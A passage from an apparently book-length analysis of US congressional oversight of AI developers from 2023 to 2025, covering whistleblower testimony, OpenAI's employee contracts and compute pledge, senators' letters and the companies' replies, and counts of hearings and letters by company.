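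Toner first wanted developers of high-stakes AI systems to disclose their training data, safety tests, real-world incidents and internal deployments (the use of a model inside the company before its release). She also asked for public funding for research on measuring AI systems, and for outside audits. The government would license the auditors rather than the models, and the auditors could see confidential material that companies would not publish. She also wanted more technical expertise in government and clearer rules on who is liable when AI causes harm.

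To the objection that regulation slows innovation, she replied with credit cards. Once the rules made banks pay for fraud, banks developed better security.

Harris favored licensing. When Kennedy asked what good a license would do, Harris compared it to those of lawyers and doctors, who can lose theirs for breaking their profession's code. Kennedy then asked what the code for AI should contain, and Harris said that systems should not harm people, discriminate or give harmful advice, which is too general to test a model against. Mitchell's proposal was easier to turn into a rule. She suggested that the law should specify what companies must show, such as equal performance across protected groups, and let them work out how to achieve it.

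Padilla asked about agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had just made to give the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, access to their models before and after release. Toner and Mitchell welcomed the agreements but had not seen the details. Toner expected much of the testing to happen in private, which she thought reasonable, and said Congress would have to ask the institute how well it was working. This arrangement differs from what Saunders requested, because results a company shares with an agency may never reach the public.

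Saunders, Mitchell and Toner wanted better protection for whistleblowers. Existing laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and few laws applied to the conduct that worried these witnesses. For example, an engineer who thinks her employer skipped a safety test may have no violation to report. Saunders wanted the law to cover suspected risks to the public as well, and to give employees a contact in government who understands the technology. Mitchell thought existing protections were "virtually meaningless" because most American workers have no fixed contract, so a company can fire a whistleblower and give another reason.

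A law that protects any warning about risk could also protect someone who leaks trade secrets over a minor disagreement. Under a compromise proposed in the letter Saunders attached, employees would first use an anonymous channel to the company's board, regulators and an independent organization. They would go public with confidential information only if no such channel existed or the channel had failed. Senators of both parties introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers in May 2025.

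### Sarah Wynn-Williams and Meta

On 9 April 2025, Hawley, by then chair of the Judiciary subcommittee on crime, heard testimony from Sarah Wynn-Williams, a director of global public policy at Facebook until 2017. Her memoir, *Careless People*, had come out on 11 March, and the next day an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting it and to stop disparaging Meta. The arbitrator based the order on the non-disparagement clause in her severance agreement, and so did not have to decide whether the book was true.

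She testified anyway, and said that Facebook had worked with the Chinese Communist Party on censorship tools while it was trying to enter China, and had been willing to give Beijing access to user data. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims" and said it does not operate its services in China, though it did not deny that it had once wanted to. Hawley said Meta was threatening her with damages of $50,000 each time she mentioned the company in public. Meta later said the figure applied to each material breach of the agreement.

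Toner stayed within her obligations and told the Senate little that newspapers had not already reported. Wynn-Williams went further and took a financial risk that few employees could afford. A year earlier, she had also filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, supported by internal documents, so investigators did not have to rely only on her memory.

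The weakest part of her testimony was about AI. She said that Facebook had briefed Chinese officials on AI from 2015, and she linked those briefings directly to the Chinese military's use of Llama, Meta's openly available model. She could speak from experience about the briefings, but she had left Facebook more than five years before Meta released Llama in 2023.

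## Three letters to OpenAI about safety and employee contracts, July and August 2024

OpenAI, like Meta, had departing employees promise not to criticize the company. Until May 2024 it also claimed the right to take back their shares if they broke the promise. That summer eight members of Congress sent OpenAI three letters about these contracts and about its safety work. OpenAI answered the first letter in nine days, but no answer to the second or third appears to be public.

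### The contracts and the complaint

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, which they earn gradually. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* that departing employees had to sign a non-disparagement agreement or lose their vested equity, the part they had already earned. If they signed and then criticized OpenAI in public, or even acknowledged that the clause existed, the company could claim the equity back.

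The news site Vox revealed these terms in mid-May 2024. Altman said that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents from 2023, with his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. On 23 May, OpenAI released former employees from their non-disparagement agreements, except where the company had also agreed not to criticize the employee.

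A clause like this works without being enforced, because people who fear losing most of their savings keep quiet. The claim that OpenAI never used it is therefore a weak defense. Kahn's sources would not let him print their names because they feared for their jobs, their equity or both.

After May, most former employees could criticize OpenAI in public, but it was less clear what they could tell the government. On 1 July one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to Gary Gensler, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), about a complaint they had filed. Whistleblowers gave Grassley's office a copy of the letter, and the office shared it with reporters, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

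Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* summarizes their four allegations. OpenAI's non-disparagement terms allegedly made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. The company also allegedly required employees to get its approval before disclosing information to federal authorities, keep quiet about violations in the agreements themselves, and give up any award the SEC pays to whistleblowers whose information leads to large penalties.

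An SEC rule forbids anyone, including private companies, to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency. In 2023 the energy company Monolith Resources paid $225,000 because its separation agreements made employees give up whistleblower awards. The OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to fine the company for each improper agreement, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs*. Such fines could have totaled far more than Monolith paid. It wasn't clear whether the agreements were still in effect, according to Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs*. The SEC rarely confirms that it is investigating a company, and no penalty against OpenAI over these contracts is publicly known.

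### Twelve questions from five senators

The Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024) published the first letter, dated 22 July. Schatz signed it with three other Democrats (Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico, Peter Welch of Vermont and Mark Warner of Virginia) and Angus King, a Maine independent. They asked Altman 12 questions and gave him until 13 August to answer. Democrats controlled the Senate and Warner chaired its Intelligence Committee, but the five did not write on behalf of any committee, so OpenAI had no legal duty to reply.

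Letters were among the few tools senators had that summer. ITPro Today's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe* reported that the chances of a comprehensive AI law that year were dwindling as Washington turned to the election. The senators opened by citing five news reports, including the Washington Post's on hurried safety tests of GPT-4o and The New York Times' on the 2023 hack. They cited no internal documents, so they had little to check OpenAI's answers against.

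Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July, almost two weeks before the deadline. The Washington Post put his letter online, so the public could read both sides of the exchange. The table lists the questions beside the answers. It leaves four answers unclassified because neither the press accounts of Kwon's letter nor the members of Congress who later quoted it described what he wrote on those points, though he may well have answered them.

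| No. | Question | OpenAI's answer | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Will you honor your pledge of 20% of computing power for safety research? | Yes, over several years and across the whole company | Promise, with a new account of what the pledge meant |
| 2 | Will you stop enforcing permanent non-disparagement agreements? | Yes, unless the agreement is mutual | Restatement |
| 3 | Will you drop other terms that could punish critics, such as a power to keep them out of share sales? | OpenAI has never canceled vested equity and will not | No answer on share sales |
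| 4 | How can staff raise concerns, and have any raised concerns about cybersecurity? | Through an anonymous "Integrity Line" and other channels; nothing on cybersecurity concerns | Probably a new fact on the channels; no answer on the concerns |
| 5 | How do you stop criminals and foreign adversaries from stealing your models? | – | Unclassed |
| 6 | Do you follow the whistleblower rules that you set for your suppliers? | The staff handbook bans retaliation and allows reports to government agencies | Restatement, with new detail |
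| 7 | Do independent experts test your systems before release? | Yes; OpenAI consulted more than 100 outside experts on GPT-4o | Restatement, with a higher number |
| 8 | Will independent experts take part in your testing and governance? | OpenAI cited its new Safety and Security Committee | Restatement |
| 9 | Will you let US agencies test your next foundation model before release? | "Moving towards an agreement" on early access | New fact, but not yet a promise |
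| 10 | How do you monitor models after release, and what misuse have you found? | – | Unclassed |
| 11 | Will you publish assessments of the models you have already released? | – | Unclassed |
| 12 | Can you document how you will meet your White House commitments? | – | Unclassed |

The figure of 100 experts comes from a Washington Post story carried by the Portland Press Herald. OpenAI gave the figure as more than 70 when it launched GPT-4o in May. Neither number shows how long the experts had or whether they could test the version that OpenAI released. The Post had already reported that the company squeezed its tests of the model into a week, so the senators would have learned more by asking for the dates of the tests.

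OpenAI's answer to the eighth question was even less responsive. The senators asked whether independent experts would join bodies such as the Safety and Security Committee. Kwon pointed to the committee's review of the company's policies, but Altman was a member of the committee at the time.

The fourth question was partly about whether employees had raised concerns about cybersecurity. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already said in a June interview that he sent the board a memo criticizing the company's security. Eight weeks after the letter, Saunders told the Senate under oath about weaknesses that would have let engineers steal GPT-4.

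The tenth of the twelve questions was probably the best. The senators asked how widespread a pattern of misuse would have to be before OpenAI's monitoring was very likely to catch it. Companies tend to report the abuse they have found, which doesn't show how much they missed. An answer such as "we would probably notice 1,000 users doing this, but not ten" would let outsiders judge the monitoring.

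### What OpenAI had promised to spend on safety

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. The team aimed to find ways within four years to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", meaning a fifth of the computing capacity it had bought or reserved by then.

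Further down in the announcement, OpenAI described the commitment slightly differently, saying it would devote the 20% over four years to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". The new team was its chief bet, but it expected many teams to contribute. OpenAI listed the safety of current products such as ChatGPT separately, as existing work that the new team's research would add to.

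A year later, the five senators asked whether OpenAI would honor its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources" to research on AI safety. OpenAI's original pledge was narrower. It covered 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, and it was for research on superintelligence alignment.

Kwon corrected the first error but kept the second. He wrote that OpenAI had committed at least 20% of the computing resources it "had secured" to AI safety over a multi-year period. He added that the commitment was always meant for safety efforts across the company, "not just to a specific team". He was partly right, since the 2023 announcement said that many teams would contribute, but it did not say that safety work on existing products would count. If it does count, OpenAI could meet much of the pledge with work it would have done anyway, such as training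 ChatGPT to refuse dangerous requests. Kwon's reading of the pledge is the most important thing the public learned from the letter, and the senators' loose wording made it easier for him to offer it.

Nobody outside OpenAI has measured whether the company is keeping the pledge. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of the compute secured by July 2023, and that executives routinely turned down its requests for more chips. One said that OpenAI had never set a clear way to calculate the figure. The team did not know whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of it in the last year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. It had disbanded the team days before his article appeared, after Sutskever and Leike resigned.

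In April 2026 The New Yorker reported that the team had received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, according to four people who worked on the team or closely with it. OpenAI had pledged a fifth. In a passage quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, a researcher says that most of this compute was on the oldest cluster with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. Leike told the magazine that the announcement of the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool". OpenAI disputes that it saved better hardware for profitable products.

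That comparison mixes two different totals. If OpenAI had secured, hypothetically, 100 million chip-hours by July 2023, the pledge would come to 20 million, or an average of 5 million a year for four years. If the company then used 250 million chip-hours in the first year, the team's 5 million would be only 2% of its compute, and OpenAI would still be on schedule. The New Yorker's figure alone therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its pledge. Kahn's reporting is stronger evidence, because his sources compared what the team received with the compute secured by July 2023. But the four years run until July 2027, and OpenAI could still claim that it will spend most of the total near the end.

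The senators had asked for a percentage only if OpenAI did not plan to honor the pledge. If it did, they asked only for a description of the steps it was taking, so Kwon avoided having to give a percentage by answering yes. They should have asked how many chip-hours OpenAI had secured by 5 July 2023, how many it had since spent on superintelligence alignment in each quarter, and which projects it counted. OpenAI could have refused to answer, perhaps by claiming that the numbers were trade secrets, but a refusal would have been easier to notice than a vague yes.

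### Shares that a former employee cannot sell

OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange. Its employees have mostly cashed in their equity through tender offers, in which the company lets investors buy shares from staff. OpenAI could therefore punish a critic severely without canceling their equity, because a former employee kept out of these sales might have no practical way to turn the shares into money.

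The senators' third question asked OpenAI to remove any other contract terms that it could use against people who raised concerns, such as exclusion from tender offers. Kwon's reply did not mention tender offers, but said that OpenAI had never canceled anyone's vested equity and that its May and July notices confirmed it would not, whatever agreements people had signed.

OpenAI should have found it easy to answer with a clear yes, since it had reportedly told its staff that former employees could take part in the share sales. The company may have wanted to keep control over who sells and how much for reasons unrelated to critics, but Kwon could have kept that control and still promised not to use it against people who spoke out. Without that promise, a former employee who was thinking of criticizing OpenAI still had some reason to stay quiet until after the next sale.

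### Grassley's request for records

Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August, the day after Kwon's reply, and set a deadline of 15 August. He signed as ranking member of the Budget Committee and, as a member of the minority, could not compel an answer. Before he went public, his staff had spoken to OpenAI's on 19 and 29 July and asked for records.

He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms from its agreements and requested copies of the new versions. He asked how many employees had sought permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities and whether OpenAI had granted it, and he requested the records of each request. He also asked how many SEC investigations the company had faced since 2023 and what the basis and outcome of each had been.

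The second request was a good way to test the whistleblowers' allegation that employees needed the company's permission to talk to the government. If they did, OpenAI might have records of who had asked, and records of refusals would be strong evidence that it had broken the SEC's rule. An answer of zero would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that nobody had anything to report or that nobody dared to ask. The third request was more pointed than it looks, because The Wall Street Journal had reported in February that the SEC was examining whether OpenAI misled its investors.

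In response, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told The Washington Post that the company had "voided non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees back in May" and had since updated its documents. That claim was too broad, because Kwon had told the five senators a day earlier that mutual agreements were an exception. Bourgeois also said that OpenAI's whistleblower policy protected the right to go to any government agency. Altman wrote on X the same day that OpenAI wanted current and former employees to feel comfortable raising concerns.

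Grassley still did not have the numbers or the records. His spokesperson, Clare Slattery, said his staff had asked OpenAI for its past and current employment agreements but had not yet received them. OpenAI may have privately provided some documents later, but neither side appears to have published any.

Grassley had a much better chance of getting the records once he chaired the Judiciary Committee, but he introduced an AI whistleblower bill in May 2025 instead of publicly pressing OpenAI for them. His office's press release, *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still described restrictive agreements at AI companies as a current problem. Ten months after his letter, the public was still relying on OpenAI's word for what its contracts said. Princeton CITP, writing about the same bill, could report only that the company "claims to have since rectified" its agreements.

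### Warren and Trahan question the reply

The third letter came from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2024) published it on 8 August, with a response due by 22 August. The letter, addressed to Altman, has five numbered questions with 19 lettered parts and includes quotations from Kwon's reply.

Kwon had written that OpenAI sent former and current employees notices about their contracts in May and July 2024. Warren and Trahan asked for copies of the notices and the updated contracts. Kwon had also written that the staff handbook let employees report to any government agency. The lawmakers asked which document would govern if the handbook conflicted with an employee's signed agreement. An employer can usually change a handbook at any time, but a signed agreement stays in force until the parties change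 it or a court strikes it down. An employee whose agreement was stricter than the handbook would have had good reason to see a lawyer before contacting the SEC.

They also followed up on the safety board that Altman had described to Kennedy in June 2023, more than 13 months earlier. Kwon called it the Deployment Safety Board and wrote that it approved the release of models "above a certain capability threshold". Warren and Trahan asked what the threshold was and how the board made decisions. They wanted a flowchart showing who could veto a release and who could overrule a veto. They also asked for an account of every time a product had bypassed OpenAI's safety protocols, citing Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India as an example.

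The last group of questions was about Altman's investments. Citing The Wall Street Journal, Warren and Trahan wrote that his holdings were worth at least $2.8 billion and included a growing number of start-ups that did business with OpenAI. He controlled 7.6% of the social media company Reddit. When OpenAI announced a deal to train its models on Reddit's content, Reddit's stock rose 10.5% and Altman's stake gained $69 million. He had also invested more than $1 million in the chip developer Rain AI, and OpenAI later signed a letter of intent to buy $51 million of Rain AI's chips.

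They asked for OpenAI's new policy on conflicts of interest, a list of any investigations into Altman's conflicts, and whether the company had made him sell any holdings or stay out of decisions. They argued that these deals might strengthen his incentive to release products quickly regardless of safety. That link is weak, because Altman gains from the Reddit deal whether or not OpenAI tests its next model properly. The conflicts deserved an inquiry, but they have more to do with whether OpenAI paid a fair price than with whether its models are safe.

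OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply. Part of the reason may be the way members of Congress use these letters. Grassley's office gave his letter exclusively to The Washington Post, and Warren and Trahan shared theirs exclusively with The Verge, according to its article *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI's safety record* (2024). This is sensible, because a letter applies pressure mainly through publicity. But the senders get most of the attention on the first day, when they have only their questions to report. A missed deadline two weeks later rarely makes news unless they announce it.

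### How many reports did the Integrity Line receive?

Warren and Trahan also asked about the Integrity Line, which Kwon had presented as a way for staff to raise concerns anonymously, including about AI safety. They asked how many reports it had received, how many had reached the board, what had resulted from them, and whether OpenAI had penalized any employees who made them. OpenAI does not appear to have published any of these figures.

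Kwon wrote that OpenAI had introduced the line in March 2024, but OpenAI (2026) gives April. The difference may only reflect a gradual start, and either way the line was at most five months old when Kwon offered it as a safeguard. The number of reports it had received would have shown whether many people had used it, and if they had, the senators would have wanted to know what the reports were about.

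In a version of its policy on raising concerns marked October 2024, OpenAI (2024) lets employees go to a manager, the human resources department, the legal team or the Integrity Line. The policy bans retaliation even when a concern turns out to be unfounded and forbids staff to try to identify anyone who reports anonymously. It also states that employees may report to the SEC and other agencies and give them documents. This addresses part of the whistleblowers' complaint, provided that no agreement an employee has signed contradicts it.

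The policy was much weaker on the kind of concern that Saunders and Toner took to the Senate. OpenAI would investigate alleged misconduct and could send those reports to the board's audit committee. It sent concerns about "business or policy decisions", including product launches, to the teams responsible for the subject. Under "AI safety", it listed only violations of laws, regulations or company policies. An engineer who thought a launch left too little time for safety tests, but could not point to a broken rule, might therefore have her concern sent to the people who had chosen the date. OpenAI also asked employees not to investigate on their own.

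OpenAI has since revised the policy. The table of contents of what appears to be the new version, published by OpenAI, has headings for AI safety concerns and for how the company handles them, separate from those for misconduct. This looks like an improvement, but the letters probably did not cause it. OpenAI announced the revision on 12 January 2026, 11 days after California's SB 53 took effect. That law requires the largest AI developers to give employees an anonymous way to report certain dangers. The announcement also listed the California Attorney General's Office among the agencies staff may contact, which the October 2024 policy did not.

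### Did the letters change the contracts?

OpenAI released former employees from their non-disparagement agreements on 23 May 2024, 60 days before the first letter. Vox's reporting and the resulting anger among staff are enough to explain that decision. OpenAI had also set up its Integrity Line and its Safety and Security Committee before the first letter.

The reason for the July notice is less clear. According to Kwon, OpenAI sent a follow-up message to current and former employees and updated its documents that month. Three events in July could have prompted this. The whistleblowers wrote to the SEC on 1 July, The Washington Post reported their letter on 13 July, and Grassley's staff called on 19 July. If OpenAI sent the notice before 22 July, the senators' letter cannot have caused it. The whistleblowers' complaint seems the most likely cause, because a notice about employees' rights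 is a step a lawyer would advise after an accusation of breaking SEC rules. The copy that Warren and Trahan requested would have shown when OpenAI sent the notice, and perhaps why.

The change that the letters most likely helped produce was the publication of the October 2024 policy. It partly met the requests of Schatz's group, which had asked OpenAI to describe its policy against retaliation, and of Warren and Trahan, who had asked for the handbook. But the letters were only one source of pressure, since Saunders and Toner had testified in September and OpenAI had promised its staff better ways to raise concerns long before.

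None of the three letters changed a binding rule, but they led Kwon, an OpenAI executive, to sign specific claims that others could check. His statement about mutual agreements showed that Bourgeois's "all" was wrong, and readers can compare his account of the 20% pledge with the 2023 announcement. The law on false statements may not have covered his letter, since no committee had asked for it.

### Testing by the US AI Safety Institute

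The five senators had also asked whether OpenAI would let government agencies test its next foundation model before release. They cited an April Politico report that leading companies had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute the early access it expected. Kwon answered that OpenAI was moving towards an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, a small body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) quoted Altman, who wrote on X that his team had been working with the US institute on early access to OpenAI's next model.

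The institute announced its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August. Each company would give the institute access to major new models and work with it on ways to test them. Three weeks earlier, Warren and Trahan had asked whether OpenAI's agreement would let the institute delay or halt a release, which it did not. The institute was not a regulator, and the companies joined voluntarily, so the agreements were not a binding change.

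They did lead to some testing. OpenAI gave the institute early access to a research version of o1, its next major model, which it released in September. The American and British institutes published joint test results for an Anthropic model in November and for o1 in December. Outsiders could therefore check Kwon's cautious answer, but not his answer on the 20% pledge.

The senators deserve little credit for the agreements. Kwon replied only nine days after their letter, and Altman's wording suggests that talks were already under way. Anthropic signed at the same time without having received any of the three letters, so the letters were probably not necessary. The agreements are better explained by the creation of the institute itself and the White House commitments of 2023, in which both companies had promised outside testing. The senators probably did get OpenAI to disclose the talks a few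 weeks early. That gave Warren and Trahan time to ask about the institute's powers before the companies signed, though OpenAI seems not to have answered them publicly.

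## Which companies were questioned and which were not

All three 2024 letters about safety and contracts went to OpenAI and none to Anthropic, which trained models of similar ability. Members of Congress may have written to OpenAI because of what it had done, or because it was the AI company they knew best.

### Altman's case for having few companies to watch

At the May 2023 hearing, Booker told Altman it was terrifying how few companies affected so many people's lives. He said Microsoft backed OpenAI, while Google backed Anthropic and also had its own products. He asked whether this worried Altman. Altman said he expected many people to build models but only a few companies to build the most advanced ones, according to the transcript published by the Senate Judiciary Committee.

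Booker asked whether that was dangerous. Altman saw both dangers and benefits. He said the benefit was that Congress would have fewer companies "that you really have to keep a careful eye on", but he thought there should be enough of them to give consumers a choice. Marcus was more worried, and described a risk of "technocracy combined with oligarchy", in which a few companies influence what people believe using systems trained on data that outsiders can't see.

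Later in the hearing, Altman told Booker that there needed to be "incredible scrutiny on us and our competitors", GeekWire reported. He said the cost of training would keep the number of leading developers small.

Altman had a point, because a committee with a small staff can question five companies more thoroughly than fifty. But this helps only if someone actually oversees the five, and a company that expects to be one of them has an interest in making the argument. Agencies' funding and expertise may also matter more than the number of companies. Blumenthal said at the same hearing that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would still "run circles around them" if the agencies lacked money and scientific expertise.

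### Police patrols and fire alarms

In an influential 1984 account of congressional oversight, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued that Congress did supervise federal agencies, but mostly in a way that other scholars had overlooked. Those scholars had complained that Congress neglected this work.

McCubbins and Schwartz called the familiar method "police patrol" oversight. Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, looking for violations and hoping that the risk of discovery will deter others. Under "fire alarm" oversight, Congress gives citizens and interest groups ways to find out what an agency is doing, complain about it, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress itself. Members then respond to the complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members would usually prefer fire alarms, because patrols take up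 time on conduct that bothers nobody, while a member who acts on a complaint can claim credit with the people who made it.

Congress's oversight of AI companies from 2023 to 2025 was mostly "fire-alarm" oversight, in which members respond to problems that outsiders raise. Federal agencies generally have to publish proposed rules and accept comments, and people harmed by a rule can often sue. No federal law gave the public a comparable view into an AI developer, so members relied on reporters, leakers and users who posted a chatbot's worst answers online.

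This makes famous companies more likely to be questioned, even if no senator cares about fame. A newspaper is more likely to investigate the contracts of a company its readers know, and a popular chatbot has more users who might notice it misbehaving. A little-known developer could skip its safety tests without anyone in Washington finding out.

### A count by company

Congress keeps no central register of members' letters, so any count depends on what members' offices publish and what reporters cover. The table covers the six AI hearings that Blumenthal and Hawley's Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, and the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing in May 2025. A company gets one point for each hearing at which a current executive spoke for it.

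The table counts prominent exchanges of letters about a developer's AI between 2023 and 2025. Three letters went to OpenAI alone in 2024, two to Meta, one to Google and one to xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot. Letters also went to groups of companies, with three sets from Warner and a pair about cloud computing from Warren and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat.

| Company | Hearings with a company witness | Letters to that company alone | Letters sent to several companies |
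|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Microsoft | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Meta | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Google | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| xAI | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Stability AI | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Amazon | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The count has large gaps. It omits House hearings, including one in June 2025 at which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, testified to the committee on China. It omits Senate hearings on narrower subjects, such as the July 2023 hearing on copyright, where Stability AI had a witness, and letters to the makers of companion chatbots. It also leaves out some letters that attracted little notice. In March 2023, for example, Senator Michael Bennet of Colorado wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap about chatbots and children. Counting that letter would raise the last column by one for four companies in the table.

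The most surprising absence is Google, which had no witness at any of the seven hearings even though it was one of the few companies Altman had told senators to watch. Meta had none either, although former employees testified about it. The heads of both companies did attend Schumer's closed forum in September 2023. Google and Meta were far better known than Anthropic, so fame cannot explain who testified. Chairs may have preferred witnesses who were willing to come and had something to say about regulation, which was true of both Altman and Amodei in 2023.

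OpenAI received three letters addressed to it alone, more than any other company, but all three came within three weeks and drew on much the same revelations. Meta received such letters over two separate events, more than any other company, while OpenAI, Google and xAI each received them over one.

### Letters to one company at a time

The first of the two letters to Meta was about the leak of its LLaMA model. In February 2023 Meta offered the model's weights to approved researchers, and about a week later someone put them online for anyone to download. On 6 June, Blumenthal and Hawley asked Mark Zuckerberg how Meta had assessed the risks before the release and what it had done since to limit the damage. They pointed out that LLaMA would write a note in which the sender pretended to be someone's son in need of money, while ChatGPT refused.

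This was a well-chosen test because it let the senators compare two companies' safeguards without relying on either company's word. Meta doesn't appear to have published a reply. The senators had treated the spread of the model as a failure, but Meta adopted open release as its strategy and six weeks later released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

The second letter, from Hawley in August 2025, followed a news report on Meta's internal rules for chatbots that talk to children.

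In October 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, because Google's Gemma model had invented a sexual assault allegation against her and cited news articles that did not exist. Within days Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers, though developers could still use the model in other ways. Google said it had never meant Gemma to answer consumers' factual questions. Of all the letters in the count, this one had the quickest visible effect.

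In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X. Three House members from both parties, Josh Gottheimer, Tom Suozzi and Don Bacon, wrote to Elon Musk, who runs xAI, to ask what had gone wrong. The company soon apologized and blamed a faulty update. It would probably have done so without the letter, because the posts had caused outrage in several countries.

That September Warren tried another approach and wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the Pentagon's decision to give xAI a contract worth up to $200 million. Congress sets the Pentagon's budget every year, so it has much more reason to answer than Musk does. That approach works only for companies that sell to the government, but by then several frontier developers did.

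Warren and Wyden came closest to following up on Booker's question in April 2025, when they wrote to Google about its partnership with Anthropic and to Microsoft about its partnership with OpenAI. The senators feared that these partnerships would reduce competition. They were responding to research by the Federal Trade Commission rather than to a scandal. In January 2024 the commission had ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over information about such deals. Its staff reported a year later that the deals could require a developer to spend much of the money it received on its investor's cloud services.

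The commission's inquiry almost fully fit the police-patrol model of oversight. It questioned both sides of the major partnerships before anyone had proved wrongdoing, and the companies were legally required to answer. Congress could have sent the same five companies a common set of questions about safety testing, but no committee seems to have tried.

### Twenty-six companies, the same nine questions

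As chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Warner wrote to AI companies in groups, including some that rarely attracted attention. In 2023 he pressed companies that had not joined the White House commitments, including Apple, Midjourney, Mistral AI, Databricks, Scale AI and Stability AI, MeriTalk reported. Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House was also recruiting companies, so it is unclear how much Warner influenced their decisions.

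Warner's largest effort was about elections. In February 2024, a group of technology companies at the Munich Security Conference signed an accord against the deceptive use of AI in that year's elections. On 14 May, Warner sent a separate letter to each of the 26 companies that had signed it (Warner, 2024), giving them ten days to answer nine questions. *Senate Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through On Commitments* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2024) lists the recipients, which include OpenAI, Google, the chip designer Arm and the electronics maker LG.

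Three of the questions applied only to social media and other platforms that distribute content, and one applied only to companies that offer generative AI. The second and sharpest question was what public education each company had undertaken in countries holding elections that year and what the engagement rate had been, a number only the company would have.

Twenty companies replied, and Warner published their answers on 7 August. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies* (2024) lists four that did not reply: the security company Gen, the data-storage company NetApp, the news-software company Nota, and the AI developer Inflection. GitHub and LinkedIn are on neither list, presumably because Microsoft owns both and answered for them. Washington Technology's *Major tech companies pledge efforts to monitor AI-based content* (2024) counted 19 replies,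 one fewer than Warner's office.

Well-known companies were hardly more likely to answer Warner. Six of the seven companies that made the first White House commitments in July 2023 replied, as did 14 of the other 17, excluding GitHub and LinkedIn. Inflection, the only one of the seven that did not reply, had lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft two months before Warner wrote. Nobody seems to have pressed it for an answer.

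OpenAI's four-page reply, written by Anna Makanju, its vice president of global affairs, came five days late. Makanju (2024) organized it by theme instead of answering the questions in order, which makes the missing answers harder to spot. The table matches her text to the six questions that applied to OpenAI.

| Warner's question | OpenAI's answer | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Do you attach labels of origin to AI-made media, and do your terms require other companies to do so? | Yes for DALL·E 3 images, and soon for Sora video; nothing on the terms | Restatement; no answer on the terms |
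| What public education have you done, and what was the engagement rate? | A fund with Microsoft to pay for training; no rate | Restatement; no answer on the rate |
| What have you given independent media and civil society? | The same fund, and access to an image detector for selected testers | Restatement |
| How have you worked with candidates and election officials? | Work with US officials, and meetings in Europe, India, South Korea and Mexico; nothing on candidates | Restatement, with some detail that was probably new |
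| Have you worked on widely available detection tools? | A detector for DALL·E 3 images with "high accuracy" | Restatement |
| How can victims of impersonation report misuse of your models? | A way to report custom chatbots in OpenAI's store | Restatement, and only part of an answer |

Makanju's letter to the senators gave no figure for the detector's accuracy, although OpenAI had published one three weeks earlier. In OpenAI's own tests, the detector caught about 98% of DALL·E 3 images and wrongly flagged about 0.5% of images not made by AI. Since the figures were already public, she had no obvious reason to leave them out.

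Warner concluded from the replies that companies had clear policies against misuse but showed a "very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing on enforcement". He also found that few offered victims of impersonation a clear way to report it. CyberScoop's *Tech giants reveal plans to combat AI-fueled election antics* reported that policymakers and experts thought the companies had kept some commitments and broken others, without being open enough about either. But Warner's statement did not say which companies had given vague answers, so no single company had to defend itself. He could have published a table showing which of the nine questions each of the 24 companies had left unanswered.

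Warner's results show the weakness of routine oversight without legal force. He reached companies that no scandal had touched and learned which would not answer, but most of the answers seem to have been general. Ahead of the 2026 elections, he wrote to companies again to follow up on his 2024 requests, this time "strongly" encouraging them to take specific steps.

### Several companies, one kind of accident

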